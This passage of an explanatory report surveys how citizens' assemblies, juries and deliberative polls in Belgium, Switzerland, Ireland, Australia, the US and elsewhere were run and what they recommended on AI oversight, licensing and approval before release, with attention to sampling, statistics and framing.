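# What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls concluded about AI risk and regulation

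## How the exercises worked and how to read their results

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are methods for learning what ordinary people think about a public question once they have had time to study it. The organisers pick a small group that resembles a population, give its members information and a chance to question experts, let them discuss the question, and then collect their views. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Choosing its members by lot, usually with quotas for age, sex, region and education, is called sortition. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes the political scientist Yves Sintomer, who says the aim is "to create a microcosm of the citizenry".

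Organisers have long used mini-publics to consider climate policy and, in Ireland, marriage equality and abortion. Since the late 2010s they have also used them to consider artificial intelligence. Belgium's foreign ministry, a Swiss technical university, an Irish patients' organisation, the European Commission and the social media company Meta have each convened at least one on AI. Participants have considered who should supervise AI, when people should be told they are dealing with a machine, who is responsible for harm, and how the technology should develop. The results take different forms, such as written text from a Belgian panel and percentages from an American poll, and these are different kinds of evidence.

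Opinion polls and public consultations each have a known weakness. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, an article in a Cambridge University Press journal, traces the weakness of polls to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance: one person's opinion hardly ever changes a policy, so few people spend time forming a careful one. Consultations attract people who feel strongly, who tend to be unrepresentative. Radio New Zealand's *Citizens assemblies* (2026), which followed a forum at New Zealand's parliament, gives the counterargument that people who come forward on their own are often the ones who know the subject or will feel the effects of the decision. A mini-public mostly leaves them out or brings them in as speakers. It estimates what a cross-section of the population would conclude after some study, which may be quite different from what the same people would tell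 a pollster.

### How an assembly works

A citizens' assembly meets over several days and ends with recommendations that its members write together. Some organisers call it a panel, and a jury is a smaller version.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers drew 16,200 addresses at random from a database of three million, sent each person a letter and received 1,170 positive replies. A web page of the foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, gives 1,070, but the final report's response rate of 7.22% fits only the higher figure. From these volunteers the organisers picked 60, with quotas for language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation and origin. They paid each participant €320, arranged childcare and offered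 hotel rooms to anyone who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels. Three participants dropped out.

On the first weekend, the 60 members tried out demonstrations of 15 AI applications and questioned experts. On the second, they split into groups by topic (work, health, defence and several others) and sorted possible developments into desirable and undesirable ones. On the third, a panel of experts criticised the draft, and the members revised it and voted as a full group on nine key messages.

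The Swiss assembly was shorter and pushed harder for concrete proposals. The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technical university in Lausanne, describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre worked with the University of Geneva and sent 7,000 letters to addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, inviting people to fill in a survey on AI and say whether they would also join an assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and free on all four days, and 40 took part in November 2025. On the first day they heard an introductory lecture and two members of parliament. By the end of the second day they had grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five and gave each to a working group, which wrote one or two objectives. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them in plenary and voted, while an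 editor changed the wording on a large screen in front of everyone.

Other assemblies followed the same pattern on different scales. IPPOSI, an Irish platform of patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened a jury of 24 people between September and December 2024, according to the Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. In the United States, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the Public Assembly on High-Risk AI with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023. Its 40 randomly selected participants came from 21 states, according to the research team's account in Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, and Brookings noted that they met online over eight days. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* explained beforehand that Zhang planned a 40-hour programme with a stipend, loaner laptops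 and childcare. A month after the assembly, Connected by Data held a People's Panel on AI in Britain. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, found that many of the Belgian messages resembled the British panel's findings.

Three more exercises date from 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, from a German association that campaigns for more public participation, covers an assembly on AI in public services in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* covers one in Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington. The European Commission's Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was larger than either assembly and focused less on AI. The Brussels Times listed AI among many themes, including social media, media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness.

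### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, the organisers ask a sample of people for their opinions, give them briefing material with arguments on each side, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then ask the same questions again. Usually they also survey a control group, which answers both questionnaires but takes no part in the discussions. The result is a set of percentages, and participants do not draft a text.

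James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran all the deliberative polls on AI that are relevant here. The most fully documented is a forum it held for Meta on 28 and 29 October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that the polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered 38 proposals on how AI chatbots should behave towards users, each with pros and cons. They met by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software moderated the groups without a human chair. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants, intervened when someone became uncivil, and near the end helped each group agree on questions for the experts. The four countries deliberated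 separately in their own languages, and Chang and colleagues treat them as four independent polls.

Meta's October 2023 Community Forum was its first on generative AI, but it is called the "second" because Meta had already held one on bullying in virtual worlds. A later forum on generative AI covered how AI agents should personalise what they do for users and how agents and users should interact.

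The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has since polled on narrower subjects. In October 2025, it took one sample from the whole United States and another from Colorado for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Colorado's legislature had passed a law on AI systems that make or support decisions about consumers. *People Shaping AI* concerns AI agents, programs that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies were partners in it, including Microsoft, Meta and PayPal. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* covers the lab's work with Meta on AI in wearable devices such as smart glasses.

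An informed survey is like a deliberative poll without the discussion. Respondents read a briefing and the arguments for and against a proposal, then answer questions. Informed surveys are cheaper, so samples can be much larger, but respondents don't have to respond to objections from one another.

Some events with similar names fall outside all these definitions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports the result of a June 2023 exercise in which the non-profit asked 1,000 Americans to submit and rank statements about what would make AI safe. The sample matched the population demographically, but participants rated one another's statements on a website, without the briefing or discussion of a mini-public. The 99 members of the "stakeholder assembly" in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* deliberated for one day,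 but they came as stakeholders and were not chosen by lot.

### A joint text and a percentage

Before the Belgian panel's text went to the government, the members voted on each of the nine messages. The facilitators asked, "Do you agree to put this message in the report?", and almost everyone did. A member could vote yes to a chapter while disliking parts of it, or abstain for reasons unrelated to its content. One man had no objection to the chapter about keeping a human in the loop (having a person take part in a decision that uses AI), but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate. Another objected to the environment chapter because he thought the polluter-pays principle would be hard to apply and would punish research. The chapter stayed as it was, and his objection appears in the methodology section at the back.

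So near-unanimity on a joint text shows that few members wanted to stop it, not that nearly all of them would have written each sentence. Each chapter of the Belgian text has an observation, a key message, a longer "vision" and usually a list of "avenues to explore". The members voted on the key messages. A proposal that appears only among the avenues is an idea that some members thought worth pursuing, and it should count for less than one in the key message.

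The Swiss proposals are closer to ordinary recommendations, but there is less information on how much support each one had. Five groups of about eight people wrote the drafts, and the full assembly voted on which to keep. EPFL AI Center gives no vote counts, but it reports an exit survey in which 39 participants gave the final text an average of 10.4 on a scale that runs to 11, with no negative ratings. The survey is good evidence that participants were generally satisfied, but it is of little use for judging support for any single proposal. The members approved only the French wording, so an argument that relies on one English verb would be weak. The organisers speak of 20 proposals, but the English version lists 19.

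Unlike these texts, a deliberative poll gives a figure for every proposal and shows the size of any minority. However, the organisers write the proposals, so a participant who would support a rule with one exception can only rate the rule as it stands. A high rating also doesn't show whether anyone would have thought of the idea unprompted. When 40 people who can choose any subject spend part of their last afternoon on a label for human-made work, their choice reveals something about their priorities that a rating of 8 out of 10 for the same label would not. Ratings also leave out participants' reasons, so researchers have to read the transcripts to find them.

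The two methods also differ in how well they let researchers explain why participants changed their minds. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. These are large shifts, but the panel ran for two months without a control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the weekend sessions and how much from outside events. The organisers also warn that the figures apply only to the members. In the Meta forum, a control group of 1,108 people answered the same two questionnaires as the participants, so researchers can subtract the change that would have happened without the forum.

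The table sets the exercises side by side. A dash marks a detail that the organisers' or reporters' summaries leave out.

| Exercise and organiser | Date | Country | People | Selection | Time | Remit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Assembly on High-Risk AI (Syracuse University, Center for New Democratic Processes) | October 2023 | US | 40 | Random | 8 days online | Risk assessment, accountability and harms in uses of AI | — |
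| Meta Community Forum (Meta, Stanford, Behavioural Insights Team) | 28–29 October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545, and 1,108 controls | Opt-in YouGov panels, weighted | One weekend online | How chatbots should engage with users | Ratings of 38 proposals, before and after |
| Later Meta forum on generative AI (Meta, Stanford) | — | — | — | — | — | How AI agents should personalise and interact | Deliberative poll |
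| Belgian citizens' panel (Belgian foreign ministry) | February–April 2024 | Belgium | 60 | Lot with quotas, from 1,170 volunteers | 3 weekends | How AI should develop in Europe | Nine key messages |
| Citizens' jury on AI in healthcare (IPPOSI) | September–December 2024 | Ireland | 24 | "Representative" of the population | — | AI in healthcare | 25 recommendations |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies (Stanford) | October 2025 | US, Colorado | 202 and 52; 273 and 67 controls | — | — | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | Deliberative poll with controls |
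| Citizens' Assembly on AI (EPFL AI Center, University of Geneva) | November 2025 | French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | Weighted lot, from 177 volunteers | 4 days | AI in society, members choose the issues | 20 proposals |
| Industry-Wide Forum (Stanford, six companies) | November 2025 | US, India | 503 | National samples | Online | How companies should build and deploy AI agents | Deliberative poll |
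| Forum on AI wearables (Stanford, Meta) | — | US, India | 300 and 250 | National samples | — | Privacy and governance of wearable AI | Deliberative poll |
| Snohomish County Civic Assembly | Spring 2026 | US (Washington) | 29 | Random, with quotas | 3 weekends, about 40 hours | AI in county administration | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly of North Rhine-Westphalia | April–June 2026 | Germany | 78 | Lot with quotas, from 376 volunteers | 8 days | AI in public services | Joint recommendations |
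| Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience (European Commission) | 2026 | All 27 EU states | About 150 | Random | 3 sessions over three months | Democratic resilience, with AI as one theme | 23 recommendations |

### Who agrees to take part

Organizers can choose whom to invite by lottery, but the people invited decide whether to take part. In Belgium about 7% of them said yes, and in North Rhine-Westphalia 7.5% did (376 of 5,000). In Switzerland, where the letter asked for four full days, 7,000 letters produced 177 volunteers, or 2.5%. For the Meta forum, YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people, all of whom already belonged to a panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys. A third of them expressed interest, and 1,545 took part, or 9.4% of those interviewed.

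The Swiss organisers measured the effect of self-selection, which few others have done. They compared everyone who answered their survey with the 177 who were prepared to attend. Among these volunteers, 49.2% had a university-level education, against 44.0% of all respondents, and only 6.8% placed themselves on the right of the political scale (8 to 10, where 10 is the far right), against 11.2%. The organisers then set each volunteer's probability of selection to bring the final group closer to the population. This reduced the share with a university-level education to 37.5% of the final 40, which was perhaps an overcorrection. The share on the right rose only to 8.1%, or three of the 37 who answered the question. A fourth person would have almost closed the gap, so the shortfall is too small to mean much. But even four people could do little more than three to represent the range of opinion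 on the right.

The Swiss team could not measure self-selection at the earlier step, when 7,000 letters brought 734 answers. They suspect that the subject put off people who did not feel familiar enough with AI. If so, the missing people are those an assembly on AI most needs to hear from. Quotas can correct for differences that the organisers have data on, such as age, sex, education and region, but not for differences in curiosity, trust in public institutions or free time at weekends.

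It is hard to say which way this pushes the results. Belgian members began with an average of 4.9 out of 5 on the statement that AI has many useful applications, so almost none of them doubted it, yet their average worry was 3.5. About 60% of the Meta forum's participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Chang and colleagues weight the answers by age, gender and education and conclude that they hold for each country's general population. That conclusion is too strong, because weighting cannot show what the people who turned down a weekend of discussion about chatbots would have thought.

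The same study partly addresses this by drawing its control group from people who had also expressed interest. However, 38.9% of those invited to the weekend came, while 73.8% of the controls filled in their second questionnaire, so part of any gap between the groups may reflect who was willing to give up two days.

Some panels deliberately differ from the population. Belgium wanted a third of its panel to be between 16 and 25, because many people that age would vote in a European election for the first time that year, and ended up with 38% aged 16 to 24. This may explain any strong concern for schools or young people in that panel's text.

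### How large a gap must be

Chance alone can also produce a difference between the groups in a deliberative poll, and the likely size of that difference can be calculated. If half of all American adults supported a proposal and discussion changed nobody's mind, Stanford's 202 participants and 273 controls would still show slightly different percentages, because each group is a different sample of people.

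Write p for the level of support and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups. The typical size of a chance difference, its standard error, is

√( p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ ).

With p at one half, the standard error of the gap between participants and controls in the national sample is √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Chance differences stay within 1.96 standard errors about 95 times out of 100, so the gap has to exceed roughly 9 points to be distinguished from chance. For Colorado, with 52 participants and 67 controls, the standard error is 9.2 points and the gap has to exceed about 18.

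If 58% of participants and 50% of controls supported a proposal, the result in the national sample would be compatible with no effect. In Colorado, even 65% against 50% would be. The gap needed to show an effect is largest when support is near 50%. Near 80% support, it falls to about 7 points for the country and 14 or 15 for Colorado. A claim that Coloradans differ from other Americans on a proposal needs a similarly large gap, and most such claims will not have one.

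The real thresholds are probably somewhat higher. The formula assumes a simple random sample, but polls of this kind usually weight their respondents, which adds noise. Testing many questions also produces false positives, since one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance at the usual standard. The Meta forum had 38 proposals in four countries, which makes 152 comparisons, so chance alone would produce seven or eight apparently significant results.

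Changes within one group are easier to detect than differences between groups, because each person is compared with themselves. The share of American participants in the Meta forum who thought that AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Chang and colleagues count that 4.6-point rise among 393 people as statistically significant. A gap between the participants and the 238 American controls would need to be about 8 points to be significant. But the news could also have caused a rise among participants. To estimate the discussion's effect, researchers subtract the controls' change from the participants' change, which they call a difference in differences.

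This arithmetic does not apply to a vote in an assembly. Members have spent days persuading each other, so their votes are not independent observations, and a 90% vote among 40 people does not estimate the share of a country that agrees. Max Rashbrooke, a panellist at the New Zealand forum, suggested that 100 representative people would reach much the same conclusions as the whole country would if it could fit into one room. This could be tested by running several assemblies at once, with the same question but different members, and comparing their texts. The similarity Davies saw between the Belgian and British panels slightly supports Rashbrooke's suggestion, but the evidence is weak because Davies works for the organisation that ran the British panel.

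### What the question leaves out

Organisers decide what a mini-public is for, and that determines much of what it can say. Andrew Butler, a constitutional lawyer at the same New Zealand forum, said that every study of these exercises stresses the framing of the issue, among other things.

The Belgian panel considered three questions: how its members saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities they associated with it, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The organisers suggested that members discuss how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU or anyone else should do, reasoning that the field moves fast and detailed advice would soon be out of date. They also left out how AI works, saying that the expertise of citizens "is social and human, not technological". The members wrote many concrete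 suggestions anyway and filed them under "avenues to explore". But the organisers had steered the discussion away from matters such as how engineers should test a model before release or which models a licence should cover, so the Belgian text is a poor guide to citizens' views on them.

Petit and Oleart, who watched all three weekends, think the questions took the development of AI for granted, which put contesting it outside the panel's scope. The wording supports them on scope, since all three questions assume that AI will keep developing. They also argue that the panel served existing policy and that the experts mostly gave positive perspectives on AI, with deepfakes an exception. In the organisers' defence, the members chose their own sub-themes, the speakers answered points that members had raised, and the organisers skipped an opening lecture to avoid imposing a frame. However, the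 EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, two months before the first weekend, so the panel was commenting on a settled law.

Swiss members had more freedom, choosing the five issues in their final text without being given a list of topics. But speakers influence which issues members think of, and the main lecturer came from the centre that co-funded the assembly with a foundation. Participants rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. The rating is reassuring about tone, but people new to a subject can't easily tell which topics a speaker has left out.

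A deliberative poll has a narrower scope, because it is limited to the questions in its questionnaire. Stanford's national poll of October 2025 dealt with the proposals in Colorado's law, which covers predictive algorithms in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing, but not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The poll can show how people divide legal duties between the developer that builds such a system and the deployer that uses it on others. It did not cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In the forums with companies, the sponsor's interests determine the subject. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, which discussed how chatbots should treat the people who use them. The 2025 industry forum was about how firms should build and deploy agents. Outside academics and non-profits checked that its briefing materials presented balanced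 arguments on each question, but they could not add questions outside the forum's subject, such as whether a company should need a permit before it offers an agent at all.

The Irish jury, the county assembly in Washington and the German state assembly each covered a single domain, while the European panel on democracy had so many themes that AI could take up only a fraction of three sessions.

### Silence is not rejection

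Opposition is therefore only one possible reason that a demand is missing from a result. In a poll, the usual reason is that the questionnaire did not include it. In an assembly, the remit may have excluded it, the speakers may never have mentioned it, or the members may have run out of time.

In the Belgian text's chapter on human involvement, the members explain that they could not discuss all sectors in detail and therefore single out medicine and defence. The chapter's general principle mentions loan decisions in passing, but banking and insurance get no treatment of their own. This clearly does not mean that the panel accepted automated mortgage refusals. In Switzerland the procedure itself removed material. Members reduced eight clusters of issues to five by merging some and setting one aside as a separate theme, and the plenary then kept two proposals in each category. A proposal that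 ranked third was left out of the text, however many people liked it.

A small jury can also miss a minority concern by chance, even if its discussions are sound. Suppose 5% of a population holds a concern strongly enough to raise it. If members are chosen by simple lottery, the probability that none of them holds it that strongly is 29% for a jury of 24 (0.95 to the power of 24), 13% for an assembly of 40 and about 5% for a panel of 60. Quotas for age and region change this little unless the concern varies with age or region.

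A proposal counts as rejected only if a majority opposed it in the survey after discussion, it lost a recorded vote, or participants rejected it in a joint text. A single dissent, such as the Belgian member's objection to the polluter-pays principle, shows only that one person rejected the idea. Endorsement requires the same kind of evidence, so participants who were not asked about a pause in AI development can't be counted as opposing a pause or as endorsing continued development.

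The absence of an idea from an exercise's results is occasionally informative. If the remit was open, the speakers raised the idea, and the members had room to take it up but wrote about other things, they probably gave it a low priority. Of the exercises in the table, only the Swiss assembly comes close to meeting these conditions, and even there the limit on the number of proposals forced members to drop things they may have cared about. For the rest, the useful comparison is among exercises that could have produced a given demand. If four assemblies ask for a regulator and eight results do not mention one, the figure to report is four out of the number that were asked about a regulator or were free to propose one. For most demands about AI, that number is well below twelve.

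## Independent oversight and approval before release

When participants could say who should supervise AI, they generally wanted someone outside the companies. But they used words such as regulation, audit and control for very different powers. The differences matter most when a company is ready to release a system, and few of the powers participants asked for could block the release.

Six arrangements commonly go by the name of regulation:

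| Arrangement | What happens | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Specialists tell ministers or legislators what they think | No. Officials may ignore them |
| Audit body | Inspectors check a system, its data or its records against set criteria and report the result | Not alone. Someone else has to act on a bad report |
| Regulator | An authority writes or enforces binding rules and punishes breaches | Only if the law also lets it forbid a release |
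| Voluntary label | A company may apply for a mark showing that its product meets certain criteria | No. The company can sell without the mark |
| Licence | Nobody may offer the system, or run the company, until an authority gives permission | Yes |
| Market removal | An authority orders a company to withdraw a product that is already on sale | No, but it can cut the sale short |

If the authority does nothing, perhaps because it is overworked, a licence keeps the product off the market, while the other five arrangements let it go on sale. A test that a system must pass before release is therefore a licence in substance, even if nobody calls it one. A test whose failure leads only to a fine is not a licence, because the company can pay and carry on.

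One body can hold several of these powers. A medicines authority, for example, typically inspects, licenses and recalls. When an assembly asks only for "a regulator", readers therefore have to infer from the rest of its text which powers the members had in mind.

### Offices, advisers and labels

The Swiss assembly asked policymakers to "create a new federal office for AI and new technologies". According to the EPFL AI Center, the office would define and carry out a political strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values, including neutrality, democracy and peace. It would make policy, but the members gave it no power to inspect or punish companies. In a companion proposal addressed to society at large, they wanted politicians, experts and citizens to use commissions, audits and further citizens' assemblies to check that the state was carrying out the strategy properly.

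The body that would check AI itself appears elsewhere in the text, under the issue of responsible practices. There the members asked for legislation and "a specific independent audit body" to verify ethical compliance and criteria of good practice, and they added the word "label" in brackets. This can mean two things. Perhaps a company that wants the label submits to an audit, while one that doesn't want it sells its product anyway. Or perhaps the legislation makes the criteria compulsory and the body checks everyone. The bracket favours the voluntary reading, since a label is something a body awards to those who qualify, and the word "legislation" favours the compulsory one. On neither reading does the body approve systems before release. The same issue also covers the conduct of people and organisations that use AI, much of which has nothing to do with putting a product on sale. (The assembly's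 other label, a mark for work made by humans, concerns transparency.)

The Belgian panel focused more on expert advice. Its members wanted governments to have experts as knowledgeable as the industry's own. According to the report of the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, these experts should be advisory, neutral, independent and public. Elected officials would still make the final decision and would have to be open about how they used the advice. The members thought that the EU's many levels of power slow its decisions and that working with experts could help it keep pace with the technology, so they advised against long procedures such as expert committees. They also suggested pairing an elected official with an expert, as companies sometimes pair a general manager with a technical one. They recognized that this might give lobbyists more influence and proposed "maximum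 transparency" to counter it.

That advice is meant to speed up government, which is a different aim from holding back a product. Faster decisions could help an authority that approves products, but the members did not propose such an authority.

### Penalties and removal from the market

The Belgian members were tougher on companies in other chapters. In the environment chapter, they proposed an EU regulation that would "systematically assess any use of AI against various criteria". If a use failed, the supplier would pay a financial penalty. Developers who committed to reducing the climate impact of their systems could receive money or access to infrastructure.

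"Any use of AI" covers spam filters as well as diagnostic tools, but the assessment would ask only whether a system is worth the energy, water and materials it consumes. The members had been discussing whether polluters should pay, and decided that a system's value to society mattered even more. They reasoned that AI for healthcare saves lives, so its environmental impact is acceptable. They did not mention safety in their reasoning. They expected the penalty to deter suppliers from launching "useless applications" without holding back innovation, because useful applications would keep their advantage. A rich supplier could still launch a useless application and pay the penalty. The same chapter suggests an eco-label and an ecological score that people would see before downloading an app, which would inform buyers without restricting sellers.

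In the chapter on the EU's position in the world, the members wanted the EU to be able to check the datasets used to train AI models. They worried that companies outside Europe train their algorithms on foreign data, with foreign assumptions about matters such as privacy, and then sell them to Europeans. The members did not say what the EU should do if an audit found problems. They also suggested a European working group to monitor how the AI Act is implemented and keep citizens informed.

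The strongest power in the Belgian text is over market access. The members wrote that Europe must be able to force companies to take AI systems off its market "in the event of misuse of their technology or non-compliance with European rules". The non-compliance part added little, because the AI Act already allows national authorities to order the withdrawal of systems that break its rules. The misuse part goes further because, read literally, it means a company whose system obeys every rule could lose access to the European market if somebody misused that system. The members did not say whose misuse they meant, and a legislator would have to settle that before drafting a law.

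All of these ideas, from the assessment to removal, are among the "avenues to explore", which carry less weight than the key messages. One key message, however, also bears on release. The members had been surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people, as low risk, and they wanted them moved to high risk because of the damage they do to people and to democracy. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the law's requirements, before the system goes on the market. The members did not mention this assessment, but if legislators had followed them, deepfake systems would have needed one before release. It would have been a weak check, because for most kinds of high-risk system the provider does the assessment itself, with no independent overseer.

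In the Belgian text, "licensing" refers to copyright. The members wanted AI developers and others to get permission before using somebody's creations.

### Two health juries and the approval of medical AI

The clearest demands for approval before release come from medicine, where approval was already familiar. IPPOSI's jury in Ireland considered whether the country should use AI more in healthcare. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that more than 500 people expressed interest and 371 completed a detailed application. An independent process then picked 24 of the applicants at random to match census data. The jurors heard witnesses in six online sessions, then met in person for a weekend of drafting, where they agreed on 19 recommendations. They added six more by online vote in December.

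Jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors (20 of the 24) chose one of the first three, so it could pass even if four jurors loathed it and the other 20 were only willing to live with it.

A citizens' jury in Ireland called for a regulator for AI in healthcare, to be set up by law. According to The Irish Times, the regulator would develop and enforce standards for those using AI, including "its licensing, data governance and monitoring". It would also impose penalties for breaches and publish reports on compliance. The jurors also wanted a separate independent commissioner to inform the public, make recommendations on how AI uses people's health data, look for ways to strengthen compliance and handle complaints. Silicon Republic's *Citizens' jury wants an AI healthcare regulator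 in Ireland* quotes the jury's term for the commissioner, a "public interest watchdog", and adds that the jurors wanted further legislation to "close gaps" in the EU's AI Act. They also asked for contingency plans in case AI systems fail.

The Irish jury most likely wanted a compulsory licence for one sector, healthcare. The regulator might license the system, so that no hospital could use a diagnostic program without its permission, or the user, so that a hospital or clinician would need permission before working with AI at all. But the journalists' wording doesn't rule out optional licences with standards set by the regulator. The proposal didn't come from hostility to AI. The Independent reported that the jurors wanted more funding and training to support the rollout of AI in healthcare, and in their open letter to two ministers they called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland".

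*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on a national jury of 30 adults that met in March and April 2023, for 15 days online and three in Sydney. Recruiters wrote to 6,000 households and got 109 eligible replies, a rate of 1.8%, compared with 2.5% for the Swiss assembly. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to take part may have been more civic-minded than most. Two jurors missed the final meeting because of illness, and a recommendation needed 24 votes from the remaining 28.

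The jurors wanted Australia to approve an AI system only if its performance is "equal to or better than" the standard care patients already get. A developer submitting a system to the regulator would have to disclose the system's purpose, efficacy, training data, flaws and limits on use. Both recommendations passed unanimously. The jurors also wanted independent reviewers to assess the research behind a system, and wanted studies of screening tools to reflect real clinical practice. Once in use, a system would have to meet the same standard again at regular intervals, and monitoring, auditing and reporting would be compulsory.

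This is approval before release. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates some medical software as a device, but the jury called for a higher and more explicit standard. Carter and colleagues note that the existing approach covers some of what the jurors wanted, such as scrutiny of training data. Assessing effects on clinicians and on the health system as a whole would need other procedures.

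The bar is also expensive to clear, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose doctors detect 85% of cases of some disease, and a developer wants to show that its system is no more than five percentage points worse. With the usual statistical standards (95% confidence and an 80% chance of success if the system really is as good as the doctors), a trial with separate groups needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 800

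patients with the disease in each group. If one person in a hundred has the disease, that means screening around 80,000 people per group. A trial that tests doctors and the system on the same patients can manage with fewer. And "equal to", taken literally, allows no five-point margin, so it would ask for more evidence than this.

These jurors wrote conditions partly because the organisers asked under which circumstances, "if any", Australia should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The "if any" also allowed them to reject its use entirely, but they instead declared access to AI in healthcare a universal right of all Australians.

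Other exercises in Britain also supported oversight but did not call for a licence. Carter and colleagues cite a 2018 jury of 29 people in England and Wales on automated decisions and a 50-member council on biometric technology from 2020. Both asked for independent evaluation, monitoring and auditing. More recently the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, gathered views on AI in healthcare from people across the UK. It reported that they expected rigorous safety checks and supported monitoring after a technology comes into use, but also wanted regulators to move fast enough for patients to benefit soon. The wish for speed is a stronger argument against slow licensing than against licensing itself.

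### The Maryland survey on testing before release

The most direct question about approval before release came from an informed survey, whose respondents never met. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 American adults online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The White House had recently recommended against government regulation of AI, arguing that it would stop the United States from becoming dominant in the technology.

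The proposals concerned AI programs used to make "decisions that can have significant impacts on people" in healthcare, banking, housing, education, employment, legal services and utilities. The main proposal would require any new program of this kind to pass a government-run test before anyone could deploy it, to help ensure that it would not break regulations or best practices, make biased decisions or have security weaknesses. A company could not release a program that failed, so the test would in effect be a product licence. The survey described this approach to respondents as preventative and "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". Experts from each side had reviewed the briefings and the arguments.

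| Proposal | February 2024: all | Republicans | Democrats | July–August 2025: all | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | 81% | 76% | 88% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Government may audit programs in use and order fixes | 77% | 74% | 82% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Companies disclose to government how they trained the AI | 72% | 67% | 81% | 74% | 77% | 76% |

*Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI* (Kull, Lewitus and Thomas) describes the earlier survey by the same group that produced the 2024 figures. Overall support barely moved in the 17 months between the two surveys, but the parties changed places. On each of the three proposals, Republican support rose by 8 to 10 points and Democratic support fell by 4 to 7. A Democrat was president in February 2024 and a Republican in the summer of 2025, so one plausible explanation is that people like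 a government test better when their own party runs the government. The samples also differed, with 3,610 registered voters in the first survey and adults generally in the second, which may account for some of the change. If the partisan explanation is right, agreement between the parties on a *government-run* test is less solid than either year's figures suggest, because part of each party's support depends on who is in office.

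In 2025, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported the test, compared with 79% of people nationally, so support must have been lower among people who belong to neither party. If they made up a fifth of the sample and the two parties were equal in size, about 65% of them supported it. That is still a large majority, but the party figures alone overstate national support.

These numbers may not fully reflect deliberated opinion. The briefing included opposing arguments, but respondents read it alone. They could not hear from someone who ran a small lender or had lost a job application to an algorithm, or ask what the test would cost. The description of the proposals also included a comparison with drugs, which favors the proposals because most people take the testing of medicines for granted. The respondents came from commercial panels that people join by choice, and 7.9% of those approached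 took part. The stated margin of 3 points accounts only for chance, not for bias from who chose to take part.

In the 2024 survey, 74% of respondents, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, supported a new federal agency to enforce AI rules, oversee AI development and give policy guidance. This agency is the regulator in the six-part list, and it had slightly less support than the test. Respondents also supported an international agency to inspect large-scale AI.

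### Independent of companies or of government

Participants often asked for "independent" oversight without saying whom it should be independent of. The survey that preceded the Swiss assembly suggests an answer, at least for French-speaking Switzerland. Its 734 respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to develop and use AI responsibly. Of these respondents, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes, 42% in the Swiss authorities, 27% in EU regulators, 27% in international organisations, and 10% in technology companies. Half had little or no trust in technology companies, and 83% had little or none in social media companies.

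These figures are limited evidence of what people think about independent oversight, because the question was about developing and using AI. Someone can trust a university to build a system responsibly and still want a public inspector to check it. A separate question, about who should bear primary responsibility for governing AI and its impacts, is better evidence. The most common answer was the Swiss government (31%), followed by "don't know" (27%), independent oversight bodies (17%), the EU (8%), international organisations (7%) and technology companies (6%).

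The lead over "don't know" is too small to mean anything. When two shares p and q come from the same question put to n people, the standard error of the gap between them is

√( (p + q − (p − q)²) / n ),

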